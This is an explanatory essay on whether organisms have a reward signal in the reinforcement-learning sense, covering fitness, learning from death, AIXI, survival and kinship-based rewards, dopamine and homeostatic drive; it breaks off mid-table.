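# Reward without a designer: whether organisms have a reward signal, and how evolved agents acquire their own

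## What are reward, fitness and an undesigned environment?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. A learner tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher numbers later. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the simplest algorithms to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "law of effect", under which an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action if a satisfying state of affairs follows it. In artificial systems, engineers have to decide which results earn a high number.

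Wild animals learn by trial and error too, but nobody has decided what counts as a reward for them. Natural selection shaped them, and it works through births and deaths, which mostly come too late for the individual to learn from. So it is not obvious what "reward" means for an animal, or how animals came to treat food, warmth and company as rewarding. Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked on parts of the problem. The computer scientists have done so partly by building simulated worlds in which populations of learners breed, compete and die.

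### One step of reinforcement learning

A gerbil lives in a burrow under a thicket on an African savannah. At dusk, there are seeds on the open ground around the burrow, and a jackal is hunting nearby. Reinforcement learning treats the gerbil's evening as a series of steps. In each step, the gerbil makes an observation (it smells seeds to the left and sees no jackal) and takes an action (it runs left). Its situation changes as a result, and it receives a *reward signal*, which is a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that turns situations and actions into this number. In this example, it gives 1 if the gerbil has just eaten a seed and 0 otherwise. The gerbil then uses the number to change its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, and the next step begins.

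There are many ways to change a policy. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used a common one, Q-learning, for simulated animals on a small grid. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what has just happened:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × best Q(s′, b)]

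Here r is the reward signal, s′ is the learner's new situation, and "best Q(s′, b)" is its highest estimate for any action b available there. The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1, all the gerbil's estimates start at zero, and a run to the left ends in a seed. The estimate for running left rises to 0.1. A second success raises it to 0.19, if the gerbil's estimates for the next situation are still zero. The gerbil's policy is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one occasionally, so it now usually runs left.

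The symbol γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. It matters because the learner's aim is to increase its *return*, the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The choice of γ can reverse a decision. Suppose the gerbil can choose between one seed now and a pile of three ten steps away. With γ at 0.9, the pile is worth 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05, so the gerbil does slightly better by walking to the pile. With γ at 0.8, the pile is worth only about 0.32, so the gerbil should eat the seed in front of it.

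The *value* of a situation is the return the learner can expect from then on, averaged over what might happen while it follows its policy. Bare ground on the way to the pile yields no reward but can still have a high value. A *terminal state*, such as checkmate or death, is one after which nothing more happens to the learner, so its value is zero. At γ = 0.9, a gerbil that ate a seed at every step forever would have a return of 10. If the jackal killed it after five seeds, its return would be about 4.1.

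### Worlds with and without a score

This mathematics doesn't depend on where r comes from. Barto points out that the theory takes the reward signal as given and requires only a bounded function from situations to numbers. Singh and colleagues regard this as both a strength and a weakness, because the same equations can cover thirst and drug addiction but don't explain why an animal would have one reward function rather than another.

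The programmer of a chess program defines success by writing +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the program can play millions of games. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that reward functions designed by humans have worked very well for tasks with a clear goal, such as getting the highest score in a game. In open environments, on Bailey's account, there is no clear task to complete, several influences act on an animal at once, new things may turn up at any time, and the animal cannot replay its past choices. Bailey does not expect anyone to find a single measure of success for an animal in an ecosystem. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that because nature defines no reward function for organisms, evolution must have given them some kind of preferences of their own.

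An *undesigned environment* is a world where nobody has specified a goal or reward function for the inhabitants. They still face real consequences, since running uses energy, eating seeds restores it, and jackals can kill them.

A simulation can be an undesigned environment, at least in part, even though a programmer wrote every line of it. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, built a world in which simulated prey gain one unit of energy from each food item, spend energy on moving, and die if they run out of energy or a predator eats them. The researchers fixed those rules and chose the four things that could count as good or bad for an animal: eating, moving, having other prey in view and having a predator in view. They left open how good or bad each should be. A simulated environment can therefore be more or less undesigned,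 and it helps to check what the programmers settled in advance.

### Fitness

Nature does have *fitness*, an organism's expected reproductive success. Opponents of Darwin's theory have long complained that "survival of the fittest" is an empty statement, which it would be if the fittest animals were simply those that left the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports a wide consensus among philosophers of biology on the reply: fitness is a probabilistic disposition, comparable to the fragility of a glass that never breaks. A healthy, sharp-eyed gerbil may be fit and still leave no young because a jackal kills it before it can breed.

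"Expected" has to mean more than the average number of offspring. The same entry gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one organism has two offspring every year and another has one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two a year, but over two years the first line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the second by 1 × 3 = 3, and the gap keeps widening. Philosophers still disagree about the exact formula, and some, including Elliott Sober, hold that fitness belongs to traits or populations rather than to individuals. Expected reproductive success still works as a short definition, as long as it refers to a whole line of descendants.

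This makes fitness very different from a reward signal, and Singh and colleagues define the two separately. A reward function takes the agent's present state and returns a number that the agent immediately learns from. Their fitness function scores an agent's complete history in its environment, and the agent never receives that score. Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness function for their simulations themselves. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) write in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that in nature it "is not defined anywhere", and emerges as some genes survive and copy themselves more than others.

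### Two timescales

Abrantes and colleagues describe two processes that shape a brain at very different speeds. Learning quickly changes an individual's policy within its lifetime. Evolution slowly changes populations across generations, including what individuals find rewarding.

Kanagawa and Doya's simulation shows how the two can fit together. Every newborn starts with a neural network full of random numbers, so it must learn how to reach food. It inherits only a set of *reward weights*, numbers that set how good or bad each kind of event is for it. Its own offspring inherit those weights with random changes, but not the policy it learned. A run of 10.24 million steps produced between 473 and 501 generations of prey, or about one every 21,000 steps, so each animal had to learn within a span of roughly that order.

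The gerbil can learn that this year the good seeds lie to the left of the thicket. Selection cannot build that in, because the seeds will lie somewhere else for the gerbil's grandchildren. But seeds are food in every generation, and Barto expects evolved rewards to be tied to lasting regularities like this. A *proximal reward* is a reward for something available during life, such as eating, that tends to correlate with fitness. Seeds are the obvious candidate for a gerbil, and the cover of the thicket might be another.

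The word "proximal" echoes the distinction that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr drew in 1961 between proximate and ultimate causes, using bird migration as his example. A proximate cause is an immediate, mechanical influence, such as the effect of day length on a hormone in the bird's brain. An ultimate cause is historical and explains why birds migrate at all, often by the advantage that migration gave their ancestors. In *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) agree with Mayr that biologists had wasted effort on disputes in which one side was explaining how and the other why. Talking about reward can cause the same confusion. "The gerbil eats because seeds taste good" and "gerbils eat because their ancestors left more young by eating" are compatible explanations, and a full account needs both.

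Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, argues that Mayr's distinction has come to confuse two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and one between mechanism and adaptive function. He recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous. Laland and colleagues raise a more substantial objection. Mayr's scheme works well when causes run one way, from environment to organism, as in migration, where birds do not alter the seasons. It works badly for the peacock's tail, which evolved through the preferences of peahens while those preferences were evolving in response to the tail.

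When agents evolve together, the behaviour that raises one agent's fitness can change as the others adapt. If gerbils learn to avoid open ground, for example, jackals may start hunting beside thickets, and avoiding open ground may then no longer raise a gerbil's fitness. Abrantes and colleagues conclude that the reward functions of agents evolving together have no clear fixed point on which to settle.

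### Three meanings of "the reward of an organism"

A neuroscientist who speaks of the gerbil's reward probably means a signal inside its body. Barto stresses that the learner in reinforcement learning is only the part of the animal that does the reward-based learning. The rest of the animal belongs to that part's environment, including the "critic", the part of the nervous system that issues the reward signal. Barto also follows the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz in separating rewards, which are objects or events such as a seed, from reward signals, which neurons produce. In the neuroscientist's sense, the gerbil's reward is whatever activity in its brain, as it bites into the seed, makes it more likely to run left tomorrow.

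An ecologist might instead use "reward function" to mean a description of the gerbil's behaviour. Suppose she watches for a month and finds that the gerbil takes nearly every seed close to the thicket, few of those further out, and none while the jackal is in view. A reward function with +1 for each seed and −20 for each step in the open near a jackal would produce roughly that behaviour. So might one with −40, or one that leaves out the jackal and gives a bonus for being under cover. Several reward functions can be plausible given the same observations, which Bailey counts among the difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods for inferring rewards from behaviour. The gerbil need not contain anything that corresponds to the function the ecologist picks. Her description would fit just as well if the gerbil fled from jackals by pure reflex, without ever having learned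 to.

Finally, an evolutionary biologist may use "reward" to mean fitness, the criterion by which selection works. No single event in the gerbil's evening supplies it, and it has an effect only in a population. An inherited tendency to caution spreads if cautious gerbils on that savannah, with those jackals, leave more descendants than bold ones.

The three usually go together, so people rarely need to say which one they mean. When a gerbil gets a seed, the signal occurs, the ecologist records a reward, and the gerbil's chances of breeding improve. But suppose someone scatters pellets that taste of seed and contain no nourishment. The signal still occurs, at least for a while, and the ecologist still records rewards, but the gerbil is no more likely to leave young. Barto mentions real cases of this sort, in which animals eagerly eat some foods with no apparent benefit to their bodily needs,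 and animals that lack nothing work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

Suppose the jackal then catches the gerbil. Few events could matter more for selection. The ecologist's record ends, and the reward signal has no later choice to alter because, as Kanagawa and Doya put it, "individuals cannot learn from death".

In the strict sense, a reward is a number that a learner receives after each step and uses to change its later behaviour. The first question is whether the internal signal, the observer's description or the criterion of selection fits this definition. The second is how intermediate rewards, such as those for food, safety or company, could arise without anyone designing them.

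## Can death or offspring serve as the reward an animal learns from?

A penalty for dying and a point for each descendant look like the obvious rewards for an animal, since natural selection works through births and deaths. There is a short argument that neither can do the job:

1. A reward works by changing the later behaviour of the learner that receives it.
2. Death leaves no later behaviour.
3. The count of an animal's descendants is complete only after the animal has died.
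4. So neither death nor the number of descendants can guide the individual's learning.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a reward signal. Even if the jackal's bite sets off a huge negative signal in the gerbil's brain, the gerbil will never act on it.

Premise 3 is compatible with an animal having young while it is alive, because its total number of offspring can stay unsettled long after it mates. In the experiment behind *Multivariate selection drives concordant patterns of pre- and postcopulatory sexual selection*, six male and eight female guppies lived together in each group for only seven days. Female guppies can store sperm for several months, and 54 of the females in the experiment later produced a second brood. A male guppy could easily die before the last of his young are born.

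An animal's fitness can also change after its last offspring is born. Reznick, Bryant and Holmes (2005), in *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, describe the "grandmother" hypothesis, which holds that women live long past menopause because grandmothers increased the fitness of their children and grandchildren. Some correlational studies of human populations support it, but there have been few experiments. If it is right, a woman's choices can still affect her fitness decades after her last child is born.

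### A 5% risk of death

Give a learner +1 for every step it is alive, and a discount factor of 0.99. A life with no danger in it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Now suppose the gerbil makes one dash across open ground, with a 5% chance that the jackal catches it, and is perfectly safe afterwards. The value of the dash is:

1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × 100 = 95.05

So the dash costs the gerbil 4.95, and is worth making only if something on the far side adds more than that. (If every step carried the same risk, life would be worth only about 16.8.)

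A program that restarts after each death can learn this difference by trial and error. Suppose it has already learned that a safe life is worth 100. When it makes the dash and lives, the result is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. When it dies, the result is 1, because a terminal state has a value of zero. Over many lives, 95% of the results are 100 and 5% are 1, so the program's estimate eventually fluctuates around their average of 95.05.

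A gerbil can die only once, so it never gets this data. As long as it is alive, every dash it has made has come out at 100, the same as a step inside the thicket. At a 5% risk per dash, the fatal dash will be the twentieth on average. Only that dash could have lowered the gerbil's estimate, but it kills the gerbil before the gerbil can use what it would have learned.

### Learners that get another life

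Artificial learners routinely learn from death. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) describes a game in which some players die, by running out of health or walking into lava, while others play on. The program replaces a dead player's actions with "do nothing", freezes its health and hides it from the other players. The model controlling the player keeps receiving observations, so it should be able to learn that a dead player achieves nothing more. Training over 100 million interactions did not produce a feared feedback loop in which better players live longer, get more training and pull further ahead.

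This works because the neural network that controlled the player keeps what it learned when the player dies and uses it in the next game. The same is true when many agents share a policy, as the simulated animals do in Bailey's ecosystem, so one animal's fatal mistake can improve the survivors' choices. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) points out that standard training is far from natural conditions because it repeatedly restarts the world. A natural environment persists, and each generation inherits it as the last one left it.

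The closest natural counterpart to the restarted program is a lineage. A lineage of gerbils, for example, grows more cautious as jackals kill its bolder members. In that sense a population can learn from deaths, but the young gerbils receive no reward signal from those deaths.

Most theory about learning by trial and error assumes that the learner can get back from any situation to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. It therefore doesn't cover a learner that has only one life and tries everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. It studies "asymptotically optimal" agents, which in any computable environment eventually do about as well as is still possible from wherever they have ended up. This standard is modest, since an agent trapped in a pit meets it by doing as well as anyone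 could there.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent that meets this standard will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they count as being incapacitated. (The proof assumes that the agent's real environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever.) For any action the agent neglects, there is some computable environment in which trying it once more would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can never rule this out, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of the things it tries has a chance ε of destroying it each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

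### Near misses and the deaths of others

A gerbil that escapes from a jackal with a torn ear can still change its behaviour. But if its only reward is +1 for each step it is alive, the step in which the jackal tore its ear earned +1, like every other step. The gerbil learns to avoid jackals only if pain has a negative reward of its own. It is then learning from pain, a proximal reward that stands in for the risk of death.

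Much the same is true of a gerbil that watches the jackal catch its sister. The sight can change the gerbil's later behavior if the gerbil finds it frightening or can work out that the same thing might happen to itself. Its sister's death doesn't change its own count of living steps, so the fear must come from another source, such as evolution. Some simulated prey have evolved an innate fear of predators.

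Animals can also learn from others that have survived. Cohen and colleagues formalize this idea to get around their own theorem. Their agent, Mentee, never explores. When it expects to gain enough information, it hands control to a mentor and learns from what follows. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and rarely needs to hand over control. The weakness is that the mentor must avoid disaster without Mentee's help. A young gerbil that follows its mother benefits from following an animal that has survived long enough to breed, although she may just have been lucky.

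### Predicting death with a model

An animal that can predict the results of its actions doesn't need to die to learn which ones are fatal. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester (2018), in *Fractal AI*, start with the simplest survival reward, which is 1 for any state in which the agent is alive and 0 for any state in which it is dead. Their planner simulates many possible futures before each move and favours moves that lead to more varied and more rewarding ones. But the method assumes a nearly perfect simulation, and they acknowledge that an agent must learn to simulate its world before it can plan this way. This leaves open how a gerbil's model of the world could come to include the fact that jackals kill gerbils.

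AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, is the extreme case for this question. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those generated by simpler programs, and updates the weights as evidence comes in. It then takes the action with the highest expected return. No computer could run AIXI, but mathematicians can prove theorems about what it would do.

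Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose to read the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, in the sense that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions:

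probability of death after action a = 1 − Σ P(e | history, a)

The sum runs over every observation-and-reward pair e that could come next. If the probabilities add up to 0.95, AIXI treats the action as having a 5% risk of death.

Martin and colleagues prove that this agent behaves exactly as if death were an inescapable state with a reward of zero at every step. The zero follows from the fact that rewards stop when observations stop, and nobody puts it into the agent. So an agent can take its own death into account without an explicit idea of death.

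Because death is implicitly worth zero, it is the worst possible outcome when all rewards are positive and the best when all are negative. An agent that knows its environment will avoid certain death in the first case and seek it in the second. Subtracting 2 from the gerbil's reward for each living step, for example, makes that reward −1. A safe life is then worth −100, and the dash is worth −1 + 0.99 × 0.95 × (−100) = −95.05. The dash was worth 4.95 less than staying safe, and now it is worth 4.95 more. In a world without death, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change which policy is best. Whether a learner prefers to stay alive therefore depends on whether the rewards ahead of it add up to more or less than zero.

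An agent that already knows the dangers can use them in its plans. AIXI has to learn them, so the argument from death applies to it. Suppose an agent starts out considering two worlds equally likely, one in which each dash carries a 5% risk of death and another that is identical except that the dash never kills. If the agent survives 20 dashes, it gives the dangerous world a probability of about 26%. If it survives 100, the probability falls to 0.6%. Martin and colleagues prove in general that each time AIXI survives a real risk, it shifts belief from the true, dangerous world to the safe copy, and that its estimate of the risk goes to zero. Only its own death could count in favour of the dangerous world, and that is an event "from which the agent can never learn". Near misses don't help it tell the two worlds apart, because they are equally common among survivors in both.

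AIXI does better with dangers it avoids. If it suspects from the start that stepping off a cliff is fatal and never tries it, nothing in its experience counts against the suspicion. It may also decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which can save it from the fate of the agents that try everything. A model can keep an individual away from a danger, provided the belief in the danger comes from its starting assumptions or indirect evidence.

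Hutter has since become less sure that the missing probability means death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying, and suggest reading it as ignorance about what comes next. In their example, the best action depends on the reading. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2 but carries a 50% chance that the interaction stops. They weight the first step by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1. If stopping means death, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose the safe one. If stopping means only that the agent can't predict what follows, an agent that assumes the worst still expects 1 per step, the lowest reward in this world. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, which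 makes it the better choice.

Conventions differ even on whether to count the rewards an agent collects before it dies. Under one definition of value in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a future in which the agent dies after two steps contributes nothing, not even the rewards from those two steps.

### Births

Births are a better candidate than death because a parent is often alive to experience them. An animal could have a signal that responds to a newborn, and that signal would be a reward in the strict sense. So the argument doesn't rule out learning from births.

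Learning this way would be slow, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, a birth 500 steps away adds less than 0.7% of its full reward to the value of what the gerbil does now. The gerbil also couldn't tell which of those 500 choices had helped. It would get no feedback until its first litter, so it could starve before learning anything about food.

A birth is also only part of fitness. A reward for each newborn would be the same for a pup that starves in its first week as for one that grows up and breeds, and it would give a parent no credit for feeding either. A male guppy whose young are born months after he mated may have no event to respond to.

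### Survival as a reward

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, set out to derive a reward from the aim of staying alive. Yoshida objected that earlier researchers had written survival rewards by hand, with no guarantee that an agent which maximised them would survive. The derivation starts from the probability of surviving T steps, which for any given course of events is a product:

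P(alive throughout) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here each p is the chance of surviving one more step from the agent's current state. Reinforcement learning maximises sums, and taking the logarithm turns a product into a sum. So the reward for each step is:

rₜ = log P(alive at the next step | present state)

The reward is log 1 = 0 for a step with no risk of death, about −0.05 for a step with a 5% risk, and about −0.69 for a step with a 50% risk. The agent receives these rewards while it is alive, because they depend on its risk of dying and not on whether it dies.

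Maximising these log rewards is not quite the same as maximising survival. Yoshida shows that when a policy can lead to many courses of events, the average of the summed logs is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true survival probability. Suppose one policy leads with equal chances to perfect safety or to a 50% risk of death. The agent survives 75% of the time, but its average log reward is −0.35, the same as for a fixed 71% chance of survival. A second policy with a fixed 72% chance of survival would score higher, even though it is more dangerous.

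Yoshida tested the reward on a grid of three squares by three. The agent has a battery that loses 1% at each step. One object on the grid recharges it by 5% and another is poison, and the agent doesn't know at first which is which. Survival is certain at a battery level of 60%, and its chance falls to about 41% at a level of 30%. Overcharging is dangerous too. Eating the poison halves the chance of survival for that step. When E is the battery level, the reward works out as:

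r = −(E − 60)²/1000, with a further −0.69 after eating poison

So in this world, rewarding survival is the same as penalizing departures from a *setpoint*, the level at which a body keeps an internal quantity such as temperature or blood sugar. An agent that acted at random lasted at most about 25 steps. The learner survived longer and longer as it trained. It kept its battery near 60% and typically ate no poison.

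The agent learned this over thousands of lives, since Yoshida restarted the world after every death. In principle, it could learn some of this in a single life, because a falling battery reduces its reward long before it dies. But calculating that reward requires the survival probability for every state. Yoshida assumes that this probability is available to either the body or the learner, and suggests that evolution might supply it. The gerbil would then be born with a body whose hunger increases about as fast as its risk of starvation.

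If rewards are never positive, dying can also look better than living, as AIXI's case showed. Suppose the agent faces a spell of hunger with a total reward of −3. If it counts death as the end of all rewards, taking poison gives −0.69 plus a 50% chance of the −3. That comes to −2.19, so the poison looks better than the hunger alone. Yoshida's derivation avoids this by adding up the danger over all T steps, including steps the agent might not live to reach.

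### Fitness as a reward

Survival is only part of fitness. Abrantes and colleagues tried to write down the rest in a method they call Evolution via Evolutionary Reward. Each simulated agent carries a list of genes, and the kinship k between two agents is the fraction of their genes that match. At every step, agent i receives:

rᵢ = Σ k(i, j), summed over every agent j alive at the next step, including i

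A gerbil with two living pups that each share half its genes would get a reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step. At its last step, it receives a final reward equal to the discounted sum of its kinship with everyone alive at each step after its death. If its two pups lived forever and the discount factor were 0.9, this final reward would be 10. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its family in a good position when it dies.

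The final reward depends on events that haven't happened yet. One solution is to run the simulation forward before giving it. With at most 100 agents and a discount factor of 0.9, 88 further steps are enough to get within 0.1 of the correct value. To save computation, the researchers instead averaged the value estimates of the dead agent's surviving relatives, weighted by kinship, and used that as the final reward.

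The researchers tested the reward on a 50-by-50 grid where agents eat, attack each other and reproduce. Agents live for at most 50 steps and are fertile between steps 5 and 40 of their lives. In one version, every child is a clone of its parent, and five families compete. Training in this version went through four phases. Agents first learned to stay alive and to attack everyone they met. They then learned to gather enough food to reproduce, and violence within families rose as families grew. Next they learned to spare their relatives. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on part of their stored food. When the researchers blocked attacks within one family, that family ended up smaller, so the cannibalism helped its genes spread.

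Abrantes and colleagues also trained families with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary algorithm that varies a neural network's weights and keeps the variants that score well. When they put both kinds of family in the same world, those trained on the evolutionary reward consistently drove the others to extinction. CMA-ES was not designed for worlds in which the competitors are also learning, which weakens this evidence. Training also improved the survival of the founders' genes in a second version of the world, where agents had 32 genes and two parents.

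The four phases showed most clearly when the researchers rewarded agents for the food that they and their relatives collected. This reward replaced the original one, a formula for fitness based on the number of living relatives, and it sped up training. The original reward reacts late because members of a family that forages badly take a while to starve. It produced the same four phases, but less smoothly.

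No animal could compute the evolutionary reward, because that requires knowing the genes of everyone alive and estimating what happens to them after the animal's death. The researchers acknowledge that their reward comes from outside the agent and is possible only in a simulation. An agent's final reward trains a policy that other agents go on using, but doesn't improve that agent's own choices. In the world with two parents, every agent used the same policy.

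Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, start from a simpler case in which nobody is born or dies. Each agent's "inclusive reward" is its own payoff plus everyone else's, weighted by genetic similarity h:

rᵢ* = Σ h(i, j) × rⱼ

They tried it in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can give up an amount c to give the other a larger amount b, but does better individually by not helping. With this reward, helping is worthwhile when h × b is greater than c. This is Hamilton's rule, the biologist William Hamilton's condition for altruism to spread among relatives. If c is 1 and b is 3, helping a partner who shares half your genes (h = 0.5) brings in 1.5, which is more than the 1 you give up.

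In the first experiment, 64 learners, one for each possible combination of six two-valued genes, played against each other. They could recognise individual opponents but couldn't see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents whose genetic similarity to them was above the threshold that Hamilton's rule predicts. When they received ordinary individual rewards instead, they all defected. In a second experiment, the learners couldn't tell their opponents apart, and cooperation was more common when most of an agent's connections were to genetically identical neighbours. An agent that can't recognise its relatives can therefore still help them if it mostly meets relatives.

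Rosseau and colleagues then propose three rewards for worlds with births and deaths, none of which they have tested. The *longevity reward* adds up h over the different genotypes that are still alive, however many copies there are of each. The *combined reward* adds up h over all living agents, which makes it essentially the per-step reward of Abrantes and colleagues. The *replication reward* is the change in the combined reward since the previous step. Suppose the living agents are a gerbil, one clone of it, and one relative that shares half its genes:

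| Reward at the next step | Nothing changes | Another clone is born | The relative dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Combined | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Replication | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |

Under the longevity reward, an extra clone has no immediate benefit and matters only because it makes the loss of the genotype less likely. Under the replication reward, the agent receives a reward once, when the clone is born. Under the combined reward, it also receives a reward at every step that the new clone stays alive.

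All three rewards require someone to read the genes of the whole population, and the longevity reward continues after the gerbil's death for as long as a copy of its genotype survives. Only something that outlives the gerbil could learn from those later rewards. Rosseau and colleagues suggest training one neural network for all the agents, with the genotype of whichever agent it is acting for as an input, so that later animals would benefit from what the network learned from one animal's life and death.

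## Do organisms carry a true reward signal inside them?

A gerbil can learn to run left for seeds. It can't learn this from its own death, and it has offspring too rarely to learn it from births, so something else during its life must guide the learning. One view is that its brain produces a reward signal in the full technical sense. Another defines reward as the body's move back towards a healthy internal state. Supporters of the free-energy principle, a theory of how organisms perceive and act, think reward is unnecessary. Some writers hold that nature defines no reward and that animals simply inherit preferences.

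### Reward made inside the body

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent and an environment, and the reward comes from the environment. Singh and colleagues consider this seriously misleading for animals, because the critic, which produces the reward, is inside the animal even though it is part of the learner's environment. A gerbil on the savannah, for example, gets only sensations from its surroundings, such as the taste of a seed. One part of the gerbil then sends the reward signal to another, so on this view all rewards are internal.

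The best argument for this view is that no outside entity awards an animal points, as a video game does. Juechems and Summerfield make this point in *Where does value come from?*, and add that animals have no obvious channel for rewards apart from their ordinary senses. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. They call this the "reward paradox". Barto, Singh and Lewis note in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that a food reward signal also depends on how full the animal is, so the same food can vary in value.

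Juechems and Summerfield are nevertheless uneasy about treating the animal's own states as part of its environment. It may be reasonable to call hunger external to the learner, as an apple is, but it seems odd to say the same of moods and moral attitudes. These also change what food is worth, since a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam or to a committed vegetarian. Barto and colleagues can reply that a reward function may depend on any part of the learning system, including its memory and predictions. This is consistent, but the more of the mind they assign to the environment, the less the remaining "learner" resembles an animal.

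Wherever the boundary lies, some of the machinery has to be innate. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, observe that "pleasure and pain are not objective features of the physical environment", so animals must have evolved the tendency to feel pleasure in conditions that benefit their fitness. Their argument for an innate evaluator runs as follows:

1. For learning to improve an animal's behaviour, something must evaluate the results of that behaviour.
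2. If the animal learned how to make this evaluation, another evaluation must have guided that learning.
3. This chain cannot go back forever.
4. So the animal did not learn at least one of its evaluators.

The argument allows for a great deal of learned reward. A gerbil that often finds seeds under a certain bush may come to find the smell of the bush rewarding, but only because seeds were already rewarding. Psychologists call this *secondary* reward. The innate part also doesn't have to be limited to food and pain. Barto and colleagues note that children start exploring very soon after birth, before they could have learned to associate exploring with being fed, and conclude that evolution probably built in a reward for exploration.

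The argument doesn't show that there is only one innate evaluator, that it produces a number, or that it is accurate. Batali and Grundy describe the motivation system of real animals as spread across nerves, senses, physiology and biochemistry, and the evaluators that evolved in their simulations tended to distort the simulated world in systematic ways.

### What dopamine recordings show

The best-known candidate for a reward signal in the brain is the activity of neurons that release the chemical dopamine. To interpret it, we need one more formula. Many learning algorithms compare what has just happened with what the learner expected, and calculate an error:

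δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) and V(s′) are the learner's estimates of the value of its previous and new situations, and r is the reward it has just received. A positive error raises V(s), and a negative error lowers it.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets some cheese, with a reward of 1. At first the sound means nothing to the mouse, so the error when the cheese arrives is 1, and the value of the sound rises. Suppose the sound eventually has a value of 1, and ignore discounting. The cheese now produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0. The sound, if it comes unexpectedly, produces an error of 1. If the cheese then fails to arrive, the error is −1. de Font-Reaulx credits the neuroscientists Schultz, Dayan and Montague with the finding, in 1997, that dopamine activity encodes this error.

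If dopamine neurons signal reward prediction error, their activity is not the primary reward. The mouse gets as much cheese on the hundredth trial as on the first, and r is still 1, but the error has fallen to zero. Singh and colleagues give the dopamine system as an example of where an animal generates its reward signals. On the error interpretation, dopamine neurons come one stage later, and the brain must have used r to calculate the error, so the recordings are indirect evidence for r.

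They are also weak evidence for any exact formula. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) describes an artificial system with a simpler error, the actual reward minus a running average of past rewards. The paper also draws a strong parallel with dopamine, even though this error ignores the learner's situation.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) reviews evidence that the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors the body's energy supply, influences dopamine neurons. Ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, excites these neurons, while leptin and insulin, which reflect the body's stores of fat and carbohydrate, inhibit them. So the brain seems to adjust its response to food according to how much the body needs it.

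It is less clear that animals combine all of this into one number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) cites recent findings that individual dopamine neurons encode different errors for different features of an event, and that several independent pathways carry reward information from the body to the dopamine system. An animal might have many separate reward signals and no total.

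### Reward as a return to a setpoint

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that animals act to reduce "drives" such as hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin turned this idea into a reward function. They describe the body's state, H, as a list of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity h has a setpoint h*, and the drive, D, measures how far the whole body is from its setpoints:

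D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the quantities, and the numbers n and m control how steeply the drive rises with distance. If eating a seed changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Take n = 4 and m = 2, which makes the drive for a single quantity the square of its distance from the setpoint. Suppose each seed adds 2 units of energy:

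| The gerbil's state | Drive before the seed | Drive after the seed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry (10 units below its energy setpoint) | 100 | 64 | +36 |
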